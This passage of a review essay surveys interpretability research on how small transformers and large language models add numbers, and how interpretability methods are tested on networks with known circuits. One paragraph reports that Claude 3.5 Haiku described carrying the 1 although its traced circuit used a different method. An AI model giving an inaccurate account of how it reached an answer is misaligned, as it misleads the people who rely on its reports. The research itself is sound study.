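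This result fits the conjecture, but we can't learn anything from it about the circuit of a network that can add, because this network had not learned the task even at its training lengths. Binary addition is also harder than decimal addition in one respect, because in random sums half of all binary columns pass a carry along, compared with a tenth of decimal columns.

The one-layer, two-head network that Cho and colleagues compared with their design would be a much better candidate for decompilation. It adds correctly beyond its training lengths, and by Huang and colleagues' formula, its program would have only 32 lines before pruning. The method would need a small change to handle shared position numbers. If decompilation worked, the program would show what each head passes on, which the attention maps could not.

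## Large language models: how they add, compared with the school method

Small adders are trained only on arithmetic, and most read and write one digit at a time. A language model is trained on ordinary text and uses the same weights to add, translate and write code. It often has a single token for a multi-digit number. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it reads "653 + 49 =" as the four tokens 653, +, 49 and =, and writes 702 in one step.

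The model has no columns to align, and 653 and 654 are each a single token with its own entry in a table, like the numbers in modular addition. It also can't recover a carry from digits it has already written, because it writes all three digits at once. To use the school method, it would first have to split each token into digits.

Researchers mostly agree on how language models move the numbers to where the answer is computed, but disagree about what the MLPs then do with them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) patched the attention heads and MLPs of four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, the equals sign, where MLPs in the middle and late layers compute the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could read the answer at that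 position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) likewise lists five heads in layers 15 and 16 that transfer the operands when the same model adds three numbers.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for internal signals, called features, that respond to recognisable properties of the input, and drew a graph of which features influence which others. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) summarise the result as two pathways, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its units digit.

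On the exact path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer. The rough path's estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum.

For 6 + 9, the school method writes 5 and carries 1. Claude's circuit seems to need no carry, because the rough path already includes the size of the 6 and the 9. Only the last-digit lookup matches a school subtask. Two hand-set adders each use something like half of Claude's method: Ganesan's uses angles, and Litzenberger's keeps a running total. Claude's total can be much rougher than Litzenberger's, because another path supplies the last digit.

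When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this prompt contained the same features as the graph for the plain sum. The researchers propose that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped the circuit separately. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about its circuit. The evidence comes from one question to one model, though, and such graphs capture only part of a computation.

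The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger, because the researchers also found it outside plain sums. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Many small rules

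Nikankin and colleagues examined the individual neurons in the MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the models' arithmetic. Many had patterns that a person can recognise. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an operand's range or to whether it is even. The subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 fits several such rules, and each adds a little to the score of 158. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

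They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule. This figure is limited evidence, because they derived the types by inspecting the neurons and required only a 60% overlap with a rule. The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 25 neurons per layer that best fitted a given problem brought accuracy close to zero, while removing random important neurons did much less harm.

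The study's most quoted figure is that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. The circuit here is a set of attention heads and MLPs, so the figure is evidence of where the models do arithmetic, but not of which rules they use.

The human design closest to what these models learn is a lookup table cut into overlapping pieces. Such a circuit would give the same answers as the school method on most problems but share none of its subtasks. Nikankin and colleagues add that models that process each digit separately might work differently, since the school method depends on separating numbers into digits.

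### Waves and a helix

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They converted the output of each MLP and attention layer into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93 = 108, one MLP favoured every even number, while most of the MLPs favoured numbers near 108.

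Fourier analysis split these scores into long waves, which give the rough size of the answer, and short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which narrow down the last digit. A wave that repeats every 520 numbers scores 107 and 109 at 99.99% of its score for 108, so it can't separate them, but a wave of period 2 rules both out. Zhou and colleagues filtered out each kind of wave and measured accuracy:

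| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from GPT-2-XL's MLPs put its answers off by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right. Removing the short waves from its attention layers put the answers off by less than 6. GPT-2-XL therefore works out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit separately, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and here each part failed without the other, as expected if they are separate.

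Zhou and colleagues also infer that attention is mainly responsible for computing the last digit. The filter doesn't prove this. Attention first has to bring the operands to the last position, so removing its short waves may erase the operands' last digits before the model adds them.

Whether a model learns this circuit depends heavily on how it already represents numbers. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, without first training it on text, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, had no short waves and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from random weights, but 100% from all five random starts when it was given frozen number vectors from the pretrained model.

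They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose insides they could not examine. Every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10, which they take as a hint that these models use the same waves. But someone who forgets the carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, which is also off by 10, so these errors fit the school method just as well.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on every sum of two numbers up to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. Each model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix.

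The helix represents a number with only nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. Patching this nine-coordinate version of a number into GPT-J raised the score of the matching answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's full vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies add with the Clock algorithm from modular addition. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the angle for 5. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into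 an answer.

There is strong evidence for the helix but not for the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines that defines the Clock. They show that the sum ends up in the same form as the operands, which a Pizza network or a large set of rules could also produce. These models therefore represent numbers as the circular design does, but whether they perform the same subtasks remains open. The helix of the sum also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

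The helix and the bag of heuristics may well describe the same neurons. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that 1 to 2% of neurons do most of the computation. A neuron that follows a wave of period 2 in the answer also fits the rule "the answer is even", and one that peaks once every 100 numbers fits a rule about the answer's range. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly describes the circuit as parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together point to one answer.

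### Digits inside a token

Other studies find something closer to the school method of adding column by column. According to Baeumel and colleagues, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) showed that probes can extract the value of each digit from a model's internal vectors, but not the value of the whole number. This holds even for models that receive a number such as 347 as one token.

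This partly agrees with the helix account, because a circle of period 10 encodes the units digit. The two accounts differ on the tens. On a circle of period 100, 39 and 40 are neighbours, whereas a code for the tens digit jumps from 3 to 4 between them.

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether models also calculate digit by digit. They selected MLP neurons that are sensitive to one digit position and swapped their values between sums. For example, the model should give 578 for 347 + 231. With the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773, it should give 573. The swap changed the answer in exactly the intended way this often:

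| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

Digits at other positions seldom changed, so the neuron groups are specific to their positions. This is the closest match to the school method in any of these models, since each group handles one column of the addition. But the low rates for the largest model suggest that the groups miss much of its circuit. In Llama 3 8B, the groups also cover about 60% of the neurons in each layer, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed, so many of these neurons probably respond to a digit without contributing much to the answer.

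A more serious limitation is that these sums contain no carries. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) notes that most work on language models leaves out carries, and that Baeumel and colleagues' swaps did not adjust carries properly when they occurred. Without carries, the school method only adds each column separately, which a model could also do as part of many other procedures.

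### The same adder for months

The best confirmation of the wave account comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that don't look like addition, such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and later layers convert 14 into February. A designer would expect it to rotate August by half a turn instead, because it represents the months as points on a circle.

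Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching in both directions. When they copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February about as often as it answers such questions correctly without patching. When they copied the result of the August question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting 114 as a match as well as 14.

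The helix can explain the odd answer 114. Its periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because sums about months never need them.

The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in one MLP, about 0.2% of that layer. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group writes to the circle whose period matches its activity. This supports the view that neurons with simple rules and circles of numbers are two descriptions of one mechanism. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold to steer the answer by moving it around them, so later layers may also use information outside the circles.

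The months example also shows that finding a representation a designed circuit would use is only weak evidence that the model uses that circuit. The model represents the months as a circle of twelve, as a modular adder would, but it doesn't use the circle to add.

This confirmation covers one of the three models Kantamneni and Tegmark had already studied. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, also from 2026, says that researchers still lack a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. The models in these studies are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and the closed ones, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, have long had successors.

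### Carries in a model that reads digits

Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, reads and writes numbers as single digits, so it has to align columns and pass carries. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model, which writes the highest digit first, got about 86% of the digits right.

At a digit in the middle of the answer, probes on the last layer could read the last digit of the column sum 98.6% of the time and the incoming carry 96.8% of the time. These are the school method's two ingredients. But Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. If r_1 is the sum of the next column to the right, r_2 the sum of the one after that, and so on, this quantity is

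Φ = r_1/10 + r_2/100 + r_3/1000 + ...

and the carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens sum to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

Litzenberger's hand-set adder relies on this weighted sum, and Quirke, Neo and Barez could not rule it out in their small adders. If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, it should make mistakes mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. The model's mistakes followed this pattern and fitted noise of about 0.05. With that much noise, the third column to the right already adds too little to help, at most 0.027, so a model like this would fail on long carry chains.

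The pattern of errors is not conclusive, because a model that computes carries from only the next two columns would also make most of its errors near whole numbers. Wen and colleagues also changed the output from one digit to the next by pushing the last layer's vector from one cluster towards another. This is weak evidence about the carry, since the last layer's vector almost completely determines the output. They acknowledge that they have not located the circuit.

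The clearest result is that the probe's carries were less reliable than its column sums. Combining the probe's column sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, while combining the true column sum with the probe's carry gave it only 90.5% of the time. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to divide addition into the same subtasks as the school method, but it probably computes the carries by a method nobody teaches.

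### Addition written out in steps

Models can also write out the school method before answering. Dalton studied this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published versions from three successive stages of training: imitation of examples, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The sums had two, four or six digits. Writing out the steps raised accuracy significantly only in the final version, by 6.2 points. The two earlier versions also benefited more from the final version's steps than from their own.

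Probes could read the carries inside the model, but Dalton could not control them. Activation patching never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts on pairs of sums that differed in one carry. A method that searches for the best part of the vector to swap succeeded in 12.5% of attempts in the final version and 1.6% in the earliest. The model may still have an internal carry, since Dalton may have patched the wrong places.

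The model may instead reread the carry from its own text. Dalton tested this by stopping the model from attending to chosen sentences. Hiding the sentence that uses a carry, such as one that adds 2 + 4 + 1 in the hundreds, did little more harm than hiding a random sentence. Hiding both that sentence and the one before it, which usually states the carry, changed the digit in that column significantly more often than hiding a random pair. The model can apparently get the carry from either sentence. A small adder with reversed answers similarly recovers a carry from the digit it has just written.

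Hiding both sentences also affected other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so losing the carry can't explain the whole effect. Still, the written steps influence the answer in this case. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, described carrying the 1 only after it had answered, so the description could not have influenced its answer.

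## Checking the methods: known circuits and rival explanations

When Dalton's patches failed to change the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, either the model had no such carry or Dalton had patched the wrong places. A method can also make it look as if a network uses a carry when it doesn't. Researchers can measure how often a method goes wrong by trying it on networks whose circuits they already know.

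### Networks with known circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler splits a program into single operations, lists every value each one can produce, and turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head. It then arranges these parts in layers so that each comes after those it depends on, and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream.

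One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. On the input "xacx", an MLP marks each x with 1 and all other letters with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. A working interpretability method should find these two steps.

Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret because most of their weights are zero and their variables never share directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on them a "minimum bar". Even so, *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) reports recovering the exact program from the weights only a little over 30% of the time. More than 70% of the recovered programs computed the right function, so many differed from the original program but behaved the same way.

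Lindner and colleagues also tried to make a compiled sorting network more realistic. They froze its weights and trained one matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled network uses a separate flag for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seems to store a token's place as a single quantity. So training changed how the network represents numbers, even though it started from a design and was penalized for departing from it.

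### Planting a circuit during training

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each part of a compiled network's circuit to a head or MLP in a new transformer. During training, they patched matching parts of the two networks and penalised the new network if its output differed from the compiled one's.

In networks trained this way, parts with no assigned job still contributed to the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the values of the unassigned parts during training and penalise any change in the output. After this stricter training, swapping or mean-ablating the unassigned parts had little effect, but zero-ablating them still mattered. This may mean that the planted circuits don't fully describe how the networks compute, or only that zero ablation is unreliable.

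The collection has 86 networks, and Gupta and colleagues tested five automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which patches connections to find which ones matter, did best. A method that estimates the same effects from gradients, averaged over several steps, did about as well. The gradient method without averaging did poorly.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, trained a similar network on the task of choosing the right name to end a sentence. They scored each method by how often it ranked a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. They also measured how far the circuits that each method found in GPT-2 departed from GPT-2's own behaviour on this task:

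| Method | Recovery of planted circuit (1 is best) | Departure from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradients, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching found the circuits that best preserved GPT-2's behaviour, but it was worse than random at recovering the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when several change together. The two columns come from different networks, so the contrast may be partly accidental. Still, it is a reason for caution about figures such as the 0.94 of accuracy that a five-digit adder kept with only its mapped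 nodes intact, because a circuit can preserve behaviour without accurately showing how the network works.

InterpBench's networks are very small and each performs a single task. That limits what they show about language models, but it makes them fairly good stand-ins for small adders.

### Searching for the carry

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also tests whether methods can find where a language model stores the carry in sums such as 17 + 25. A method selects part of the model's internal vector as the proposed carry. The researchers then replace that part with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If that part holds the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

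Distributed alignment search, the best method on most of the benchmark's tasks, rotates the vector's coordinates until the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 65% of the time in the best layer. No method exceeded 44% on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Even replacing the whole vector, without trying to isolate the carry, succeeded 45% of the time on Llama and 35% on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's results as no better than chance and Llama's as only faint signs of success.

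The benchmark later became a public competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a new entry reached 65% on Llama's carry too, although it outperformed the older methods on other tasks.

We can't tell from these scores whether the method is poor or Llama has no carry variable, because nobody knows how Llama actually adds. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that rotations cannot isolate. The first possibility fits the other evidence on Llama 3.1 8B, which seems to combine waves of several periods when it adds. Even without a carry variable, some of the swaps could succeed because part of the vector tracks the rough size of the answer, which is related to the carry.

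### Many explanations of one small network

Sometimes several explanations pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks for "a or b" and rules out "a and b", while another checks for "a without b" or "b without a". One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. When every unit was read as a logic gate, the circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, for a total of over 45,000. The researchers then started with two XOR algorithms and looked for places in the network where either one passed every swap. They found 159, including places for both algorithms.

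Addition should allow fewer accidental fits than XOR, because an adder can be tested on ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, while the XOR network had only four possible inputs, apart from some noise. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer valid explanations for networks trained to compute several functions at once. But widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and even the small adders are much larger than those networks.

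Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two parts of a network as two incompatible explanations. This matters less for deciding whether a network follows the school method, since the 46 adders perform the same subtasks in different heads. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms both fit the XOR network perfectly. The 46-model study has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its carry swaps fit both three-valued carry states and a weighted sum of the digits.

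One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. That may be enough for an engineer, but not for someone asking which of two procedures a network learned. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt this will work, since it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation only because it uses one extra unit. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it in several independent ways.

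### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers testing for causal abstraction often don't know which part of the network's vector holds the variable they want to swap, so they fit an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the vector in new coordinates. They then swap the coordinates assigned to the variable and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as the alignment map.

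Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, some map will make any algorithm for a task match any network that performs it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable
- every layer keeps all the information about the input
- every layer can still lead to any output
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables

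Addition shows roughly why this is true. Each sum produces a different vector, so a complicated enough map can convert the vector for 653 + 49 into coordinates that include a carry of 1. If an experimenter changes that 1 to 0, the reverse map can produce a vector that makes the network write 6 instead of 7 as the first digit. The map contains all the arithmetic needed to pass the test, so the network doesn't need to represent a carry.

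Sutter and colleagues also fitted such maps in practice. With a flexible map, small networks with random weights matched, on more than 80% of swaps, an algorithm for comparing two pairs of vectors. Language models with random weights almost perfectly matched an algorithm for choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. The maps could also match this second algorithm, though less accurately, to trained models too small to learn the task.

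The simplest reply is to restrict the map, for example to rotations. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained language model, and the match improved as the model learned the task. Swaps of whole heads, like those in the 46-model study, avoid the problem because they need no fitted map, so that study's carry swaps are stronger evidence than an equally good score from a fitted map. The low scores in the carry benchmark are also more informative because the method had so much freedom to find a match.

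But restricting the map assumes that networks store variables in a simple form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks that break this assumption, though its 2025 survey found no known case in a pretrained language model. *Parasite Features* shows that even linear maps can link unrelated features to imitate a variable. In one task, the fitted map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even an exact match under swaps does not show where the network represents each variable.

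Researchers could also measure how complicated the map has to be. As Sutter and colleagues' language model learned its task, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. But Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better match is worth. Wu and colleagues handled a similar problem in networks trained on permutations by measuring how much computation an explanation saves in proving the network's accuracy.

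Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The proof relies on a map that fits every case by extreme overfitting, and does not guarantee that anyone could learn this map from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues calculated their scores on examples they had not used for fitting, so an ordinary held-out test is not strong enough. For an adder, researchers could fit the map on sums with short carry chains and test it on sums with long ones, where a map that had only learned the common cases should fail.

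### What random weights can do

A network can also contain a working circuit that depends little on the training of its inner weights. Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention heads and MLPs of transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors and the final vectors into scores. These transformers still learned to do arithmetic, whereas Sutter and colleagues' random networks couldn't do the task they seemed to match.

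A head's attention scores depend on its input vectors as well as its query and key matrices, so training the vectors can make a random head attend to useful positions. A wide MLP with random weights computes many different mixtures of its inputs, and trained output scores can pick out the useful ones. Gopalani and Hu's results on a simpler sum are consistent with this, since starting with a trained MLP made little difference to how soon their network learned.

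An attention map that resembles a design is therefore weak evidence that training shaped the heads themselves. Similarly, circles in a modular adder's number vectors show that training found a useful way to represent numbers, but the rest of the network might have been able to add using that representation before any training. Nanda and colleagues' network provides better evidence of trained inner weights, because 433 of its 512 hidden units each used a single frequency, while a random hidden layer that received several frequencies would mix them in most units.

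A useful control would be a second adder with the same architecture, data and input format, trained with its heads and MLPs frozen at random values. If it also developed one head for the new column and one for the carry, the format and the trained vectors would be enough to explain the split in Cho and colleagues' adder. If only the fully trained network showed this split, the training of its inner weights would explain more of it.

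### Comparing two networks directly

Most of these methods compare a network with a description of an algorithm. Sun and Toneva instead test whether two networks share an algorithm without first specifying it. Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether each variant's internal vectors are more similar to those of the network it was made from or those of the other network. It measures similarity by how well a linear function can convert one network's vectors into the other's.

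If the two networks use the same algorithm, the parent should be closer only about half the time. Each round makes one comparison for each network. If the parent is closer s times in n rounds, the score is

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if the parent is closer in 100 of them and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

The score separated the sorting and counting methods in the hand-coded networks. It also worked on language models choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. There it averaged 0.73 within one of the two model families tested and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of the models' circuits.

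Two adders that divide the work identically could still get a low score on this measure if one represents digits as points spaced along a line and the other as points spaced around a circle, because a linear function cannot turn the line into the circle. The method also needs a reliable map of each network's circuit to make the variants.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, went further and compared weights. Their task is to infer a linear rule from examples in the input: the network receives pairs (x_i, y_i) and has to predict y for a new x. One step of gradient descent, starting from a rule that always predicts zero, gives

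prediction = (η/N) × (sum of y_i (x_i · x) over the N examples)

where η is the step size. An attention head without the softmax computes exactly this if the new x is the query, each x_i is a key and each y_i is a value. The researchers wrote down weights that do so and trained a layer of the same kind from random starts.

The trained layer's predictions matched the design's almost perfectly, and both got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. The weights also matched after the researchers corrected for scale, which can differ because multiplying the value-output product by a number and dividing the query-key product by the same number doesn't change the layer's output. A network with weights halfway between the corrected trained weights and the designed ones had the same error as either. None of the comparisons of designed and trained adders found as close a match.

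Interpolation is a demanding test because the average of two working networks can easily fail. Take the carry detector r(x − 9) − r(x − 10) and a copy with its two units in the opposite order. In the average, each unit's output weight is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network never detects a carry. When the units are in matching order, small differences between the networks matter little. For example, averaging the first detector with 2r(x − 9.5) − 2r(x − 10) gives 1.5r(x − 9.25) − 1.5r(x − 10), which is 0 up to 9 and 1.125 from 10 on.

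The weight comparison worked less well in deeper networks. Five-layer networks did better than five steps of ordinary gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues added a step that transforms the inputs. With ten extra fitted parameters, the new design matched the networks' predictions closely. But the simple scale correction was no longer enough, and interpolation increased the error. This could mean that the weights differ, or that the researchers hadn't found the right way to align them.

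### What a test on adders would need

Neither study includes adders, and nobody seems to have used either method to compare a designed adder with a trained one. Cho and colleagues' two-head networks are the obvious place to start, since the designed and trained versions have the same number of layers and heads.

The researchers would have to pad the design to the trained network's width, then undo the differences that don't affect the result, such as the order of the heads and the rotation of the residual stream. Because a flexible alignment can create a match by itself, they should choose the alignment using some sums and test it on others, including long carry chains and numbers longer than those in training.

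The comparison also needs reference points. Comparing two adders trained from different random starts would show how similar two networks can be when neither was designed by hand. A hand-built rival with the same architecture would show whether the measure distinguishes between procedures. The rival could use a single head to read both columns, giving the new column twenty times as much weight as the old one, and leave the other head idle. If the trained adder were no closer to Cho and colleagues' design than to this rival, its resemblance to the design would be little evidence that it had learned that design.

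I expect direct interpolation to fail at first, because the design stores each digit as a plain number and the trained network may not. Researchers could work around this by giving the design the trained network's digit vectors and refitting the parts that read them. The test would no longer cover how the network represents numbers, but it could still show whether the two heads and the MLP do the same jobs in both networks.
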